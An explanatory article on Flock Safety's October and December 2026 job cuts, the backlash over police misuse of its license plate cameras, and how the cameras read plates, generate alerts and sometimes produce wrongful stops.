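# Flock Safety's 2026 job cuts and the backlash against its license plate cameras

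## Flock Safety and its license plate readers

Flock Safety is an Atlanta company that sells roadside cameras that read the license plates of passing cars. About 270 employees left in October 2026, according to Wilkins's *Flock Safety Hits Staff With Massive Layoffs* (2026). Most likely, all of them accepted an offer of payment to resign. The company laid off 391 more on December 2, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026).

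Primack (2026), in *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*, noted that the layoffs came after a series of scandals over police misuse of the cameras, which had led some cities to cancel their contracts. How much the cancellations explain the layoffs depends on how big Flock is and who pays it, and both are surprisingly hard to determine from the company's own counts.

### From homeowners' associations to police departments

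Garrett Langley, an electrical engineer in Atlanta, founded Flock in 2017 with two former colleagues, Matt Feury and Paige Todd. After a string of break-ins, he had begun to ask why the local police had so little to work with. His answer was that more than 80% of property crimes go unsolved for lack of evidence, according to a company profile quoted in *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026). A car's license plate is good evidence, but ordinary security cameras rarely captured it. The three built their first prototype at Langley's kitchen table in three weeks.

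Flock's first customers were homeowners' associations, the private bodies that run shared property in many US housing developments and charge residents for it. The product works well in a development with one or two entrances, since a camera at each entrance records every car that drives in. Four years after the launch, these associations still made up more than 40% of Flock's business, Gioino reports. By then the company was also selling to the police, a larger potential market. The United States has more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

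Price helped Flock grow. Plate readers existed long before the company did, but they cost police departments $10,000 to $40,000 per camera, according to a question-and-answer sheet from Flock Safety (2025). Flock is describing its competitors there, though nobody seems to dispute that the older equipment was expensive. Many towns started small. The city council in Addison, Texas, a suburb of Dallas, authorized plate readers as a pilot in 2018 and expanded the network in 2021, according to the Addison Police Department's *Flock Safety FAQs*.

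Flock's camera network also attracted police departments. In March 2022 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published a critical report that quoted Flock's pitch to police that any customer could search local and national cameras at no extra charge, with up to 1 billion plate records arriving each month. Each new camera made the service more useful to the departments that already had it. The company now advertises more than 20 billion records a month. Its staff grew from about 900 in April 2024 to about 1,600 before the October departures, and in April 2026 investors valued it at $8.4 billion, by Primack's figures.

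### What a plate reader does

An automated license plate reader, or ALPR, is a camera with software that photographs passing vehicles and turns each plate into searchable text. For each vehicle, the system stores a record, called a read, with the plate, time, place and an image. The software checks the plate against hot lists, which are lists of wanted plates, such as those of stolen cars or vehicles named in missing-child alerts, and alerts nearby officers if it finds a match. Most reads match nothing, but the system keeps them for a set number of days, called the retention period, so that police can search them later.

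Unlike speed cameras, which photograph drivers who break the limit so that they can be fined, Flock's cameras photograph everyone who drives past. They are not meant for traffic enforcement, although police have used at least one Flock image to write a ticket.

Ordinary video surveillance also records everyone, but an investigator using the footage has to know which camera to check and roughly when. In the search for the gunman who killed two people at Brown University in December 2025, Providence police had a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates, but no plate number. They ran the description through 30 days of stored reads from more than 70 Flock cameras, Gioino writes, and found that the car had passed 14 times since December 1. That gave them the plate number and then the rental company. To do the same with video, officers would have had to watch weeks of footage from every camera.

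Langley describes the technology as simple: "A car drives by, we take a picture." Tom Bowman, policy counsel at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Gioino that plate readers have become so common that "they are tracking your pattern of movements." Both descriptions are accurate, because each camera photographs passing cars and a police officer can combine the pictures from thousands of cameras to trace someone's movements. Most of the argument over Flock is about whether a town thinks it is buying individual cameras or a way to track people.

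Flock did not invent plate readers, and its competitors include Motorola Solutions and Axon. Critics focus on where Flock's cameras send their scans. Jay Stanley of the ACLU, quoted by TechSpot, argues that Flock's system is far more powerful than traditional plate readers because the cameras send millions of scans to servers the company runs. This arrangement is also Flock's selling point, because it lets a detective in one state find a car in another.

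### Who buys the cameras

Flock sells to police departments, retailers and homeowners' associations (TechSpot, *Flock is cutting more than a quarter of its workforce*, 2026). The menus on the company's website also list schools, hospitals, apartment buildings, places of worship, warehouses and banks (Flock Safety, *An Important Update on Our Team*). Private customers can share their license plate reads with police, so a department may be able to search cameras that no public body paid for. One drawback, according to Capelouto (2026) in *Flock tightens guardrails aimed at stopping cops from abusing its license plate*, is that private customers often work under less oversight than police forces do.

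Flock owns the cameras and leases them to customers by subscription. It also offers cities all its products under a single contract. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, puts the price at $2,400 per camera a year plus $350 for installation. That price is probably out of date, because it appears next to a count of 2,500 communities, less than half of today's. At that price, one camera would cost $12,350 over five years, which is within the range Flock quotes for buying an older reader outright. The saving from leasing is largest at the start. Contracts also come up for renewal, so a city council that has changed its mind can let one lapse.

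### How big Flock is

Flock had installed more than 120,000 cameras by August 2026, Capelouto reports, and the company gave Axios the same figure for *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, cited that figure in an August 26 letter announcing an investigation of the company. Hawley wrote that the cameras were in 49 states, according to Gioino's *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (2026). His count predates the arrival of cameras in Anchorage, Alaska, in October.

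Every source's camera count very likely comes from Flock, and the one independent tally is lower. DeFlock, a volunteer project that maps plate readers, had found nearly 80,000 when Tech Newsday reported on it. Volunteers miss cameras, and Flock's total may include some that only take video, so the two numbers need not conflict. Police searches provide a better check. A Texas police department investigating a killing searched over 103,000 Flock devices, according to TechSpot. Some customers do not share their cameras nationally, so the full network was presumably larger, and Flock's figure looks about right.

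Flock advertises more than 20 billion reads a month on an undated product page, Flock Safety's *National LPR Network*. Hawley repeated the number in his August letter but described it as 20 billion vehicles, which is misleading because a read is one car passing one camera. A commuter who drives past the same camera twice each working day adds about forty reads a month. Across 120,000 cameras, the total is roughly 5,500 reads per camera per day.

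The product page lists more than 4,800 connected police agencies, while slides that Flock Safety prepared for a city meeting list 5,000. Either figure is a little over a quarter of the agencies in the country. The page also lists more than 5,000 communities, while the slides list more than 6,000 communities and 1,000 businesses.

These labels mean different things, but people who write about Flock often use them interchangeably. An agency is a police force or similar body that can search the network, whether or not it pays. Reporters in Arizona found in November 2026 that at least eight agencies there had searched the national database without buying cameras or signing a paid contract. A customer is anyone who pays, including a homeowners' association with no police powers. "Community" is the loosest term and seems to mean a place where Flock operates. A town whose police department and shopping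 center both lease cameras might appear once under communities, once under agencies and once under businesses, so adding the figures together would count it three times.

Langley told Gioino in August that Flock was growing its customer base ten times as fast as customers were leaving. A spokesperson, Courtney Terlecki, told TechSpot (2026) that new city partnerships had outpaced nonrenewals by about ten to one. Langley's figure covers all customers, while Terlecki's covers only cities. Both ratios count customers regardless of size, so gaining a small town with five cameras would offset losing a big city with hundreds. Flock did not disclose how many customers it had added in 2026.

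### Other products

Flock told Gioino that products other than plate readers now bring in more than half of its new revenue. Its video cameras film continuously, and some can turn, zoom and follow a moving person. Its gunshot detectors use microphones to detect gunfire and alert the police. A pilot that also used them to detect human distress ended in July 2026, according to *Victory! Flock Ends Rollout of Audio “Distress Detection” of Human Voices* (2026), a post by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Flock began offering drones in October 2024, when it bought a company called Aerodome. The drones fly from a dock to the scene of an emergency call or alert, and ABC News reports that Flock calls them its fastest-growing product. Flock's search software lets an officer type a description in plain English, such as a car's color or a bumper sticker, instead of a plate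 number.

### Timeline, 2025 to 2026

- May 2025: Police have used Flock's lookup tool for at least 4,000 immigration-related searches since President Trump's inauguration in January, by a count from the news site 404 Media that BGR's *People Across The US Are Tearing Down Flock's Traffic Cameras* cites.
- August 2025: Flock halts a pilot program with two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, after confusion over what the agencies were investigating.
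- February 2026: The police chief of Mountain View, California, shuts down all 30 of the city's cameras. His department had discovered that Flock had switched on a setting that opened the city's reads to federal agencies, in violation of state law, according to recommendations on surveillance technology from the City of Berkeley (2026).
- March 2026: Boston, Flagstaff and Santa Clara suspend or end their contracts, Gioino reports. Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, had already dropped a planned link with Flock amid anger over a Super Bowl advertisement.
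- August 2026: The Washington Post reports that police officers have used the cameras to stalk women. On August 13 Flock cuts its standard retention period from 30 days to seven and says that officers will need a case number for every search. On August 26 Tempe and Cave Creek, two Arizona municipalities with opposite political leanings, end their contracts within three hours of each other.
- October 2026: About 270 employees leave through the buyout. Senator Bernie Sanders and two colleagues in Congress introduce the Ban Flock Act, which would bar federal agencies from using plate readers of any make.
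- November 2026: Voters reject Flock's plate readers in numerous local referendums, according to Wilkins.
- December 2026: On December 2 Flock lays off 391 people and promises a new product, within weeks, to guard its plate readers against misuse.

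## The job cuts of October and December 2026

Flock began its 2026 job cuts in September by offering to pay employees to resign, and about 270 left at the end of October. Five weeks later, in December, it laid off 391 more. The December figure comes from a notice Flock filed with the state of Georgia, while the October figure comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously and is not very consistent with the notice.

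### The September buyout offer

On Friday, September 18, Flock emailed its staff about a voluntary separation program, or buyout. WIRED reported on the emails. *Flock offers buyouts to workers as company faces backlash* (Sunil, 2026) and *Signs of Crisis at Flock as It Offers Employees Buyouts to Quit* (Landymore, 2026) summarize WIRED's story.

Employees had two weeks to apply, until October 2. Flock would answer by October 9, and most of the people it accepted would leave by October 29. According to Sunil, the company said it would grant the package to most applicants, which meant it could still turn some down. Employers running buyouts usually keep that right because otherwise a whole team could leave at once.

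The package included several months of health coverage and would give employees who left two years to exercise their stock options. Some employees said they were offered tens of thousands of dollars, but it is unclear how Flock calculated the payments.

The two-year window for using stock options may have mattered more than it seems. A stock option is a right to buy company shares at a fixed price. Startups commonly give departing employees only about 90 days to use it. At a private company like Flock, they would then have to quickly find the cash for shares that may be hard to sell, and sometimes pay a tax bill as well. With two years, a former employee could wait to see whether Flock went public, was sold or lost value.

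People familiar with the plan told WIRED that some employees might take the buyout because of speculation that Flock would sell part or all of its business. One of them pointed to the year's vandalism of Flock cameras as a sign that something had to change. Garrett Langley, the chief executive, had already said on the All-In podcast in August that the worst damage from the backlash was to "internal morale," and that employees were going on X and Reddit and asking why people were so angry with them.

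In its emails, Flock said the program gave employees "greater agency" and was the "most generous" package the company had ever offered. WIRED's sources suspected that Flock would have to lay people off if too few resigned, and they said that lost contracts could leave it short of its revenue goals. If they were right, employees who wanted to stay were taking a risk, because nobody outside management knew whether layoffs would follow or on what terms.

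### The October departures

On October 9, the day applicants were due an answer, the Guardian reported that Flock planned to cut about 18% of its staff, or roughly 270 of some 1,500 people. Reuters reported the same day that the company would cut several hundred jobs. The Guardian cited people with direct knowledge of the plans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Flock Safety to Cut About 18% of Staff After Buyout Program* (2026). The sources asked for anonymity because Flock had not yet announced the plan, and said the employees would leave at the end of the month. Flock declined to comment.

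It was not obvious at the time that these cuts were buyouts. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian's sources said the cuts came "after" the voluntary program, which could be read as a separate round of dismissals. Some journalists treated the news that way, including Miller (2026), whose headline, *Flock Safety Is Reportedly Planning Major Layoffs Now That Everyone Hates It*, presents the cuts as layoffs rather than resignations.

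Later reporting suggests that the October round was the buyout. Primack wrote in December that Flock had structured the round as voluntary separation agreements. *Flock lays off over quarter of staff after nationwide backlash* (Gibbs, 2026) describes it in nearly the same words, so it may not be independent confirmation. The financial news site EconoTimes also reported that the program affected about 270 employees, in *Flock Safety to Reduce Staff by Roughly 28% as Surveillance Backlash Grows* (2026). The dates also match the buyout's schedule. The figure of 270 surfaced on the day Flock was due to tell applicants its decision, and those it accepted were due to leave at the end of the month.

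If all 270 were buyouts, and Flock accepted a majority of applicants as it had promised, then at least 270 and fewer than 540 people applied. Even 270 is more than one in six employees, a large response to an offer that was open for two weeks.

In a layoff, the company chooses which jobs to eliminate, while in a buyout, employees apply to resign in exchange for a payment and usually sign away their right to sue. The company can refuse an applicant but cannot choose who applies, and the most eager applicants are often people who can easily find work elsewhere.

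The law also treats layoffs and voluntary departures differently. US federal law requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, but it does not count people who leave voluntarily. People who resign usually cannot claim unemployment benefits, though states differ in how they treat buyouts. Some of the 270 may still have felt they had little choice. Anyone who suspected that layoffs were next was choosing between a known payment in October and an unknown one later.

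### The December layoffs

The layoffs came on Wednesday, December 2, less than five weeks after the October leaving date. Langley and Paige Todd, the company's chief people officer, emailed the remaining staff to say that Flock was cutting its headcount by 28%. They assured these employees that their own jobs were safe, according to WSB-TV's *Flock announces layoffs, nearly 400 positions gone* (2026). Flock then posted a version of the email on its website.

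The founders gave a percentage but not the number of people laid off. Primack, who broke the story, put the number at more than 350. The exact figure, 391, came from the notice in Georgia, which local reporters soon found. *Flock Safety to lay off 28% of workforce* (Wenk, 2026) cited the figure in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution the same day.

Primack reported that each laid-off employee would receive at least nine weeks of severance pay, plus two weeks for each year at the company. WSB-TV's *Flock lays off 391 employees after nearly 300 agencies cancel or drop* (2026) also reports the nine-week minimum. By the formula Primack reported, someone with one year of service would get 11 weeks' pay, and someone who had been there since the company's founding in 2017 would get about 27.

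Few employees can have been near the top of that range, since at least 700 of the roughly 1,600 on staff before October had joined since April 2024. Anyone hired after April 2024 had at most two full years of service by December, which comes to 13 weeks' pay, or $25,000 on a salary of $100,000.

Flock also offered stipends toward COBRA, the federal program that lets people keep a former employer's health plan, usually for up to 18 months. People on COBRA normally pay the full premium, including the share the employer used to cover. Primack did not report the size of the stipends. Employees had two years after leaving to exercise their stock options, the same as in the buyout.

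It is unclear whether employees who turned down the buyout and then lost their jobs ended up worse off. Payments in both rounds could reach tens of thousands of dollars, and the stock option terms were the same. Flock had called the September package its most generous ever, but the two cannot be compared for a given employee without the formula for those payments. The clearest difference is that people who took the buyout knew in October that they were leaving and could start looking for work sooner.

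### The notice in Georgia

The notice is called a WARN notice, after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. In Georgia, employers file it with the Technical College System of Georgia, which also runs the state's services for laid-off workers. A filing gives workers advance warning and helps them get assistance finding new jobs, according to the agency's *Rapid Response* page. Employers must file at least 60 calendar days before anyone loses a job, though the state allows exceptions.

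Flock's notice lists 391 permanent job cuts, effective December 2, and a workforce of 1,409. "Permanent" means that the company does not expect to call these workers back.

The cuts took effect the day they were announced, so employees seem to have had no advance notice. It is unclear whether Flock claimed an exception. Under the federal law, an employer that gives too little notice can owe each worker pay and benefits for the missing days, up to 60. Some employers choose to pay workers instead of giving notice. Flock's minimum severance of nine weeks, or 63 days, is slightly longer than the notice period, though that might be a coincidence.

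As ABC News pointed out, the notice does not show how many of the 391 worked in Georgia. A Georgia notice can cover workers in other states. One company's entry in the Technical College System of Georgia's *Approved Public WARN Notices* lists a site in Bloomington, Minnesota, as its first location. Under federal rules, staff who travel or work away from any office generally count at the site where they are based or to which they report, so a salesperson in another state might count toward the Atlanta headquarters.

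The best clue to the Georgia share is a statement in which the Office of the Governor of Georgia said Flock had more than 250 jobs in the state. The statement is probably from 2025, since it describes Flock's 2024 purchase of Aerodome as having happened the year before. If Flock still had only about 250 employees in Georgia in December 2026, at least 140 of the 391 people it laid off must have worked elsewhere. It may well have hired more people in Georgia after the statement, but its staff there still seem to have been a minority of its workforce, so it would be a mistake to report all 391 layoffs as job losses in Atlanta.

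### How many people Flock employed

Published accounts differ on how many employees Flock had before the October departures. The Guardian put the number at about 1,500, and Primack put it at about 1,600. Both reported an 18% reduction in October, which would be 270 people by the Guardian's headcount, matching the number its sources gave, or 288 by Primack's.

Subtracting the departures from the lower starting figure leaves 1,230 employees, and subtracting them from the higher one leaves 1,312. But the notice gives a workforce of 1,409, which is 179 more than the first result and 97 more than the second. The table shows both starting figures and a third calculated by working backward from the notice.

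| Staff before October | October departures | Staff after October | The 391 layoffs as a share | Staff after December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (Bot Mutiny, from the Guardian) | 270 (18%) | 1,230 | 32% | 839 |
| 1,600 (Primack) | 288 (18%) | 1,312 | 30% | 921 |
| 1,679 (the notice's 1,409 plus 270) | 270 (16%) | 1,409 | 28% | 1,018 |

The reported figures are still inconsistent when worked backward from the 1,409 employees who remained. Adding the 270 departures gives a starting workforce of 1,679, and 270 is only 16% of that. For an 18% cut to leave 1,409 people, Flock would have needed about 1,718 employees in September and about 309 departures, and neither number matches what reporters were told.

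The most reliable headcount is 1,409, which Flock gave to a state agency in a formal filing. The others are round numbers from news stories. The filing's number also fits the 28% cut announced in the founders' email, since the 391 layoffs are 27.8% of 1,409. They would be 30% or 32% of the headcounts in the news stories.

WSB-TV and ABC News both treated 1,409 as the company's total number of employees, and the match with the announced 28% suggests that they were right. The number may leave out some employees, though, because the field on Georgia's form is for total employees "at worksite."

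Primack's early estimate of more than 350 layoffs is consistent with his other numbers, since 28% of 1,312 is 367. That figure is 24 lower than the number in the notice. The published figures don't show why the headcounts differ.

The two rounds removed about 661 people, 270 in October and 391 in December. That is between 39% and 44% of the workforce, depending on which starting figure is right. The announced cuts of 18% and 28% combine to 41%, not 46%, because the second percentage applies to the workforce that remained after the October cuts.

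Cutting 391 of 1,409 jobs left Flock with 1,018 employees, assuming that nobody else joined or left. The company had about 900 in April 2024, so the cuts reversed most of its growth over the previous two and a half years.

### The reasons Flock gave

Flock said it cut jobs to manage costs after slower growth in 2026, according to *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech* (DiRienzo, 2026). ABC News described the growth as slower than expected. A company's revenue can still be rising when it finds that it has too many employees, if it hired for a bigger increase than it got.

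Flock had already cut spending on software, travel and events before the layoffs, ABC News reported. The outlet also counted the voluntary separation program among these cost-cutting measures, which evidently did not save enough to avoid layoffs. Flock's September emails to employees about the program had instead emphasized respect and choice, though the two accounts are compatible.

In their email, Langley and Todd called the past year "the most challenging we've faced." They wrote that some of the challenges affected the whole industry and others were specific to Flock, but the passages that news outlets quoted do not identify any of them. The founders also described hearing thanks from crime victims and success stories from customers. They wrote that their commitment to the company's mission required them to keep the business healthy.

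Journalists were more direct about what had gone wrong. WSB-TV and Gibbs both put the backlash or the lost contracts in their headlines. Cox (2026) wrote in *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff* that the company's post "tacitly acknowledges" the controversy. That is a fair reading of "specific to Flock," though the phrase is vague and could also cover ordinary business mistakes. ABC News noted that the company did not specifically cite police misuse of its cameras as a reason for the layoffs. How much the backlash contributed depends on Flock's revenue, which the quoted passages of the founders' email did not disclose.

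In a summary posted with the announcement, Flock said it would concentrate on drones, responsible use of its plate readers and community safety. The founders, Langley and Todd, told staff that their view of the company's long-term opportunity had not changed. They promised a company-wide meeting to explain the layoffs further and discuss how Flock would "accelerate growth in 2027." When Cox asked for comment, a spokesperson referred him to the public announcement.

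## How the cameras identify and record vehicles

Flock's plate reader software identifies more than the plate, and it sometimes misreads the plate. But most of the known wrongful stops began with a human mistake, such as a wrong entry on a hot list.

### From a passing car to a stored read

Flock Safety's cameras take pictures when triggered rather than filming continuously. Traditional plate readers rely on infrared light, which most license plates reflect strongly. According to Flock, those readers miss cars with a paper plate or no plate, so the company added a motion trigger to photograph those cars too.

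The cameras take still pictures of the backs of vehicles. Every state requires a rear plate, but some don't require a front one, and a picture from behind is less likely to show the driver's face. San Diego's cameras, mounted on streetlights at 500 locations, also record parked vehicles, according to a San Diego Police Department report (2025).

AI then finds the plate in the picture, reads each character, estimates how likely each reading is to be correct, and identifies the state that issued the plate. It also classifies the truck by body type, make and color, and looks for distinguishing features. Flock calls this "Vehicle Fingerprint," and it can detect a roof rack, bumper stickers and decals, according to SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number*. If mud covers the plate, police may still be able to find the truck by its color and rack.

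According to a Flock Safety brochure, the camera uploads its pictures to remote servers, where this analysis takes place. The camera has its own cellular connection and can run on solar power, so a town can put one almost anywhere without laying cables.

The finished read includes the plate, the state, and the description of the truck. Roseville, a city in California, keeps its reads in encrypted storage on an Amazon cloud service for government data, according to the Roseville Police Department. The system deletes each read when the retention period ends. Customers can change Flock's default period, and Roseville keeps reads for 60 days. In Los Angeles, the retention period for Flock data was five years, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026).

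A read does not contain the driver's name, address or date of birth. Lieberman (2026) writes in *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works*, a post on Flock's blog, that the plate readers do not use facial recognition, record conversations or track phones. According to the ACLU, Flock has announced that police will be able to request live video or 15-second clips from its plate readers, so the description of the cameras as taking only still pictures is becoming outdated.

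### Alerts and searches

Police use a read in two ways. The first is the instant hot-list alert. The main national list is the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), an FBI database where police across the country enter stolen cars and wanted people. Other lists cover missing children and missing older people.

Customers can also make their own lists. Flock's brochure gives the examples of alerts for a suspended student and a known sex offender arriving on a campus, so a match does not necessarily mean police want the driver for a crime.

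People are supposed to check each alert. In Roseville, a dispatcher first compares the photograph with the listed plate and calls the agency that listed the plate to confirm that it still wants the car. Officers must then find the car and read its physical plate back to the dispatcher before stopping anyone.

The second use is searching for a vehicle after a crime. An investigator can enter a full or partial plate number, or a description of the vehicle with a place and time window, and may also be able to search cameras that other agencies share.

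Flock's FreeForm tool lets users search for vehicles with plain-English descriptions. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* gives "dark SUV with rear bumper damage" as a sample query. The page also quotes an operator at the Elk Grove police department in California, who says they sometimes had to look through 6,000 results for one car and now might get three. This is one customer's account in an advertisement, but the saving is plausible because software can compare thousands of pictures with a description much faster than a person can.

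FreeForm can also search for people, and another of Flock's sample queries is for a man in a blue shirt and a cowboy hat. According to Flock's page, these results come from video feeds, while vehicle results come from both video and plate readers. Police have used the feature to look for people at least hundreds of times, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. One search was for a "person on skateboard," and some mentioned the target's race. Flock stresses that FreeForm does not use facial recognition. That limits what the software can do, but police can often pick someone out by build and clothing, at least for a few hours.

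### How reads become a record of movements

An officer who searches for a license plate gets a list of every time and place that Flock's cameras photographed it. Sorted by time, the list gives a partial record of the vehicle's movements. Flock said in material published by the City of Bloomington, Illinois, that its cameras "cannot follow or track vehicles once they leave the camera's view," which is true of a single camera, but a search can combine records from many cameras.

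The cameras build a more or less complete record of a driver's movements depending on how many there are and on the driver's habits. In Norfolk, Virginia, which had 176 Flock cameras, a retired veteran named Lee Schmidt sued the city and learned that the cameras had recorded him 526 times between mid-February and early July. They recorded his fellow plaintiff, Crystal Arrington, 849 times over roughly the same period. The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed the case in *Flok License Plate Surveillance*.

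The cameras read Schmidt's plate about four times a day on average. That is too few reads to reconstruct a whole journey, but probably enough to show when he usually left home and which part of town he visited. At that rate, a system that keeps reads for 30 days would hold about 120 of his at any time, and one that keeps them for seven days would hold about 28.

Flock also argued in the Bloomington material that reads are not personally identifiable information, because they do not show who is in the car. This argument is weak when police do the searching, because officers can look up a plate's registered owner in state records, although the owner may not have been driving.

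### How often the cameras misread plates

Plate-reading software confuses characters that look alike, such as 0 and O or 2 and 7. Dirt, bad light, speed and plate frames make errors more likely. In February 2026 a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread a digit on an SUV's plate. Officers detained a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026).

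The software can also get a plate's state wrong. Two states can issue the same combination of characters, so this mistake can point police to someone else's car even when the software reads the characters correctly. In a 2021 test by IPVM, a publication that tests security equipment, the software got the state wrong in roughly 10% of reads, according to Gadget Review's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*.

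Flock now claims better results. Lieberman says the cameras capture over 98% of plates, read the characters with over 96% accuracy and identify the state with over 97% accuracy. If the errors are independent, the cameras capture the plate and get both the characters and the state right for about 91% of passing cars.

Lieberman does not define the 96%, though. It presumably means that the software reads 96 in 100 plates entirely correctly. If it were the accuracy for single characters, the software would read only about 75% of seven-character plates correctly.

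No independent laboratory test of Flock's current cameras seems to be public. IPVM asked Flock whether it would allow one and got no answer. The best available evidence is police departments' own counts. Roseville's police department found that 1,011 of 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles, or 71%, were misreads, according to records obtained by Business Insider. Carscoops (2026) reported that internal emails showed Flock engineers working to fix recurring accuracy problems. The Institute for Justice says the alerts came over two years and lists the case under January 2023, so some of them may predate improvements to the software.

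Roseville police still use the system and say none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. Their checks apparently worked, but a dispatcher had to review about five wrong alerts for every two correct ones.

Langley gave a much lower error rate in The Drive's summer 2026 interview, *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, saying that officers question fewer than one alert in a million. At that rate, it would take more than a billion alerts to produce the 1,011 misreads that Roseville found in 1,427 alerts. Langley's figure most likely counts only the alerts that officers report to Flock as doubtful. That would make it a poor measure of accuracy, because a busy dispatcher who sees a wrong plate may close the alert without reporting it.

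Langley also said that if the software reads every character but one with 99% confidence, and that one with only 80%, Flock stores the read but does not send an alert. He would not give the exact threshold. This safeguard should prevent many false alerts, but not those caused by high-confidence misreads.

### Why rare targets produce false alerts

Roseville's 71% is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of plates the cameras misread. It can be high even when the software reads nearly every plate correctly, because very few passing cars are on a hot list.

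Suppose a city's cameras make 1,000,000 reads, and 1 in 5,000, or 200, is of a car on a hot list. If the software misreads 5% of plates, it correctly reads 190 of those 200 and sends 190 true alerts. It also misreads about 50,000 plates in total. If 1 in 1,000 of those misreads happens to match a listed plate, the software sends 50 false alerts, so 50 of 240 alerts, or 21%, are false.

The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. All the numbers are invented for illustration, including the assumption in every row that 1 misread in 1,000 matches a listed plate.

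| Misread rate | Cars on a hot list | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 5,000 | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 198 | 10 | 5% |
| 5% | 1 in 50,000 | 19 | 50 | 72% |

Cutting the misread rate from 5% to 1% reduces the share of alerts that are false from 21% to 5%. The number of true alerts barely changes, since the software was already catching nearly all the listed cars. Flock's confidence threshold has a similar effect, because only misreads that pass it can cause false alerts.

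In the last row, the misread rate is still 5%, but listed cars are ten times rarer. The false share rises to 72%, almost exactly the 71% that Roseville found. Software that is right 95% of the time could therefore produce Roseville's result. Many other combinations could too, so the match does not prove that Roseville's cameras misread 5% of plates. A quiet suburb with few stolen cars should expect a larger share of false alerts than a city with many, even if both use identical cameras.

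### When the hot list is wrong

A camera can read a plate correctly and still lead police to an innocent driver. On August 6, 2026, officers with guns drawn stopped Amber Newell on a highway west of Milwaukee after a Flock camera flagged her car in connection with a homicide. They stopped her twice in one week. Milwaukee police said a staff member should have deleted the alert days earlier, according to Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake*.

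Comparing the photograph with the plate would not have helped Newell, because the plate matched. Calling the agency that made the entry is the only way to catch this kind of mistake, and it works only if the agency's records are up to date.

The Los Angeles inspector general found 161 alerts in August and September 2025 that officers confirmed as accurate plate matches before learning that the cars were not stolen. Another 337 alerts led to the recovery of a stolen car. A delay in updating records can leave a car listed as stolen after its owner has it back.

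The inspector general's figures came from Axon cameras inside police cars, but some news coverage blamed Flock, Axon's competitor, for the errors. Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* attributed a 32.3% error rate to cameras supplied by Flock. That percentage is 161 divided by the sum of 161 and 337, so it leaves out the thousands of alerts for which officers recorded no action. The errors it counts came from bad records, which would cause false alerts on any company's cameras, including Flock's.

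According to Langley, Flock requires entries on a police department's own list to expire after a set period, such as 7, 30 or 90 days. NCIC has no similar requirement, he said, and Flock cannot correct the FBI's data. A department can suppress a bad NCIC entry so that Flock stops sending it alerts, but other departments still receive them.

### The stop in Plymouth, Minnesota

Joel Feder, the journalist who interviewed Langley, saw the limits of these safeguards in late June 2026, when four police cars boxed him and his wife in at a store parking lot in the Minneapolis suburb of Plymouth. He was test-driving a Range Rover that officers had been tracking with Flock cameras for days, as he recounts in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates*.

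Someone misplaced a license plate during a photo shoot in Los Angeles, and the carmaker reported it missing. The plate was 3403DTM, but the police entry read 34DTM, without the two small digits in the middle. Feder's plate, 3410DTM, also had small digits in the middle. The system matched it to 34DTM and alerted the local police. An officer told Feder that four other cars with similar plates were being tracked around Minnesota that week.

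Langley said this was not a misread, and the original mistake was certainly human. But the software evidently ignored two digits that were plainly visible in the photograph, so Flock did more than pass on bad data. The Plymouth police had the same photograph and could have caught the error. Roseville's rules would have required a dispatcher to compare the photograph with the listed plate and call Los Angeles before anyone approached the car.

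The Institute for Justice, a law firm suing two cities over their plate readers, initially found 27 wrongful stops and similar errors since 2018. It attributed about one-third to machines and the rest to people who entered wrong information or misunderstood the data. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people before realizing the mistake. The firm's list has since grown to 37 entries, 29 of them involving Flock cameras.

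These are mostly cases that reached the news or a court, so they cannot show how often wrongful stops happen. The only place the firm found that regularly published its errors was Oak Park, Illinois. In a typical reporting period, police there released the driver because of data problems in at least a third of the stops prompted by Flock alerts.

Searches by description carry a different risk, since many cars look alike. In 2025 San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo without a plate number after an attempted carjacking. Flock's software found one, but it was a different car that had been five miles away at the time. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail, according to the Institute for Justice. Looking at the car makes a misread plate fairly easy to catch, but it may make a mistaken match by description seem correct.

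### Security of the devices

Outside researchers have also found security flaws in Flock's equipment. In November 2025, one published a white paper listing problems in the plate readers, the audio detectors and the software that runs on them. The software that handles the camera feed on several models accepted some administrative commands without checking who sent them, according to *CVE-2025-59403*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Other findings were minor. *CVE-2025-47824* (2025), an entry published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives a severity score of 2 out of 10 to a flaw involving unencrypted code on the plate readers.

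Flock Safety (2025) replied that an attacker would need physical access to a device and detailed knowledge of its internal hardware. The company said it would keep fixing problems through hardware and software updates, and that customers did not need to do anything. Needing physical access rules out a remote attack on thousands of cameras at once, but it is less reassuring for any single camera, which stands on a pole by a public road.

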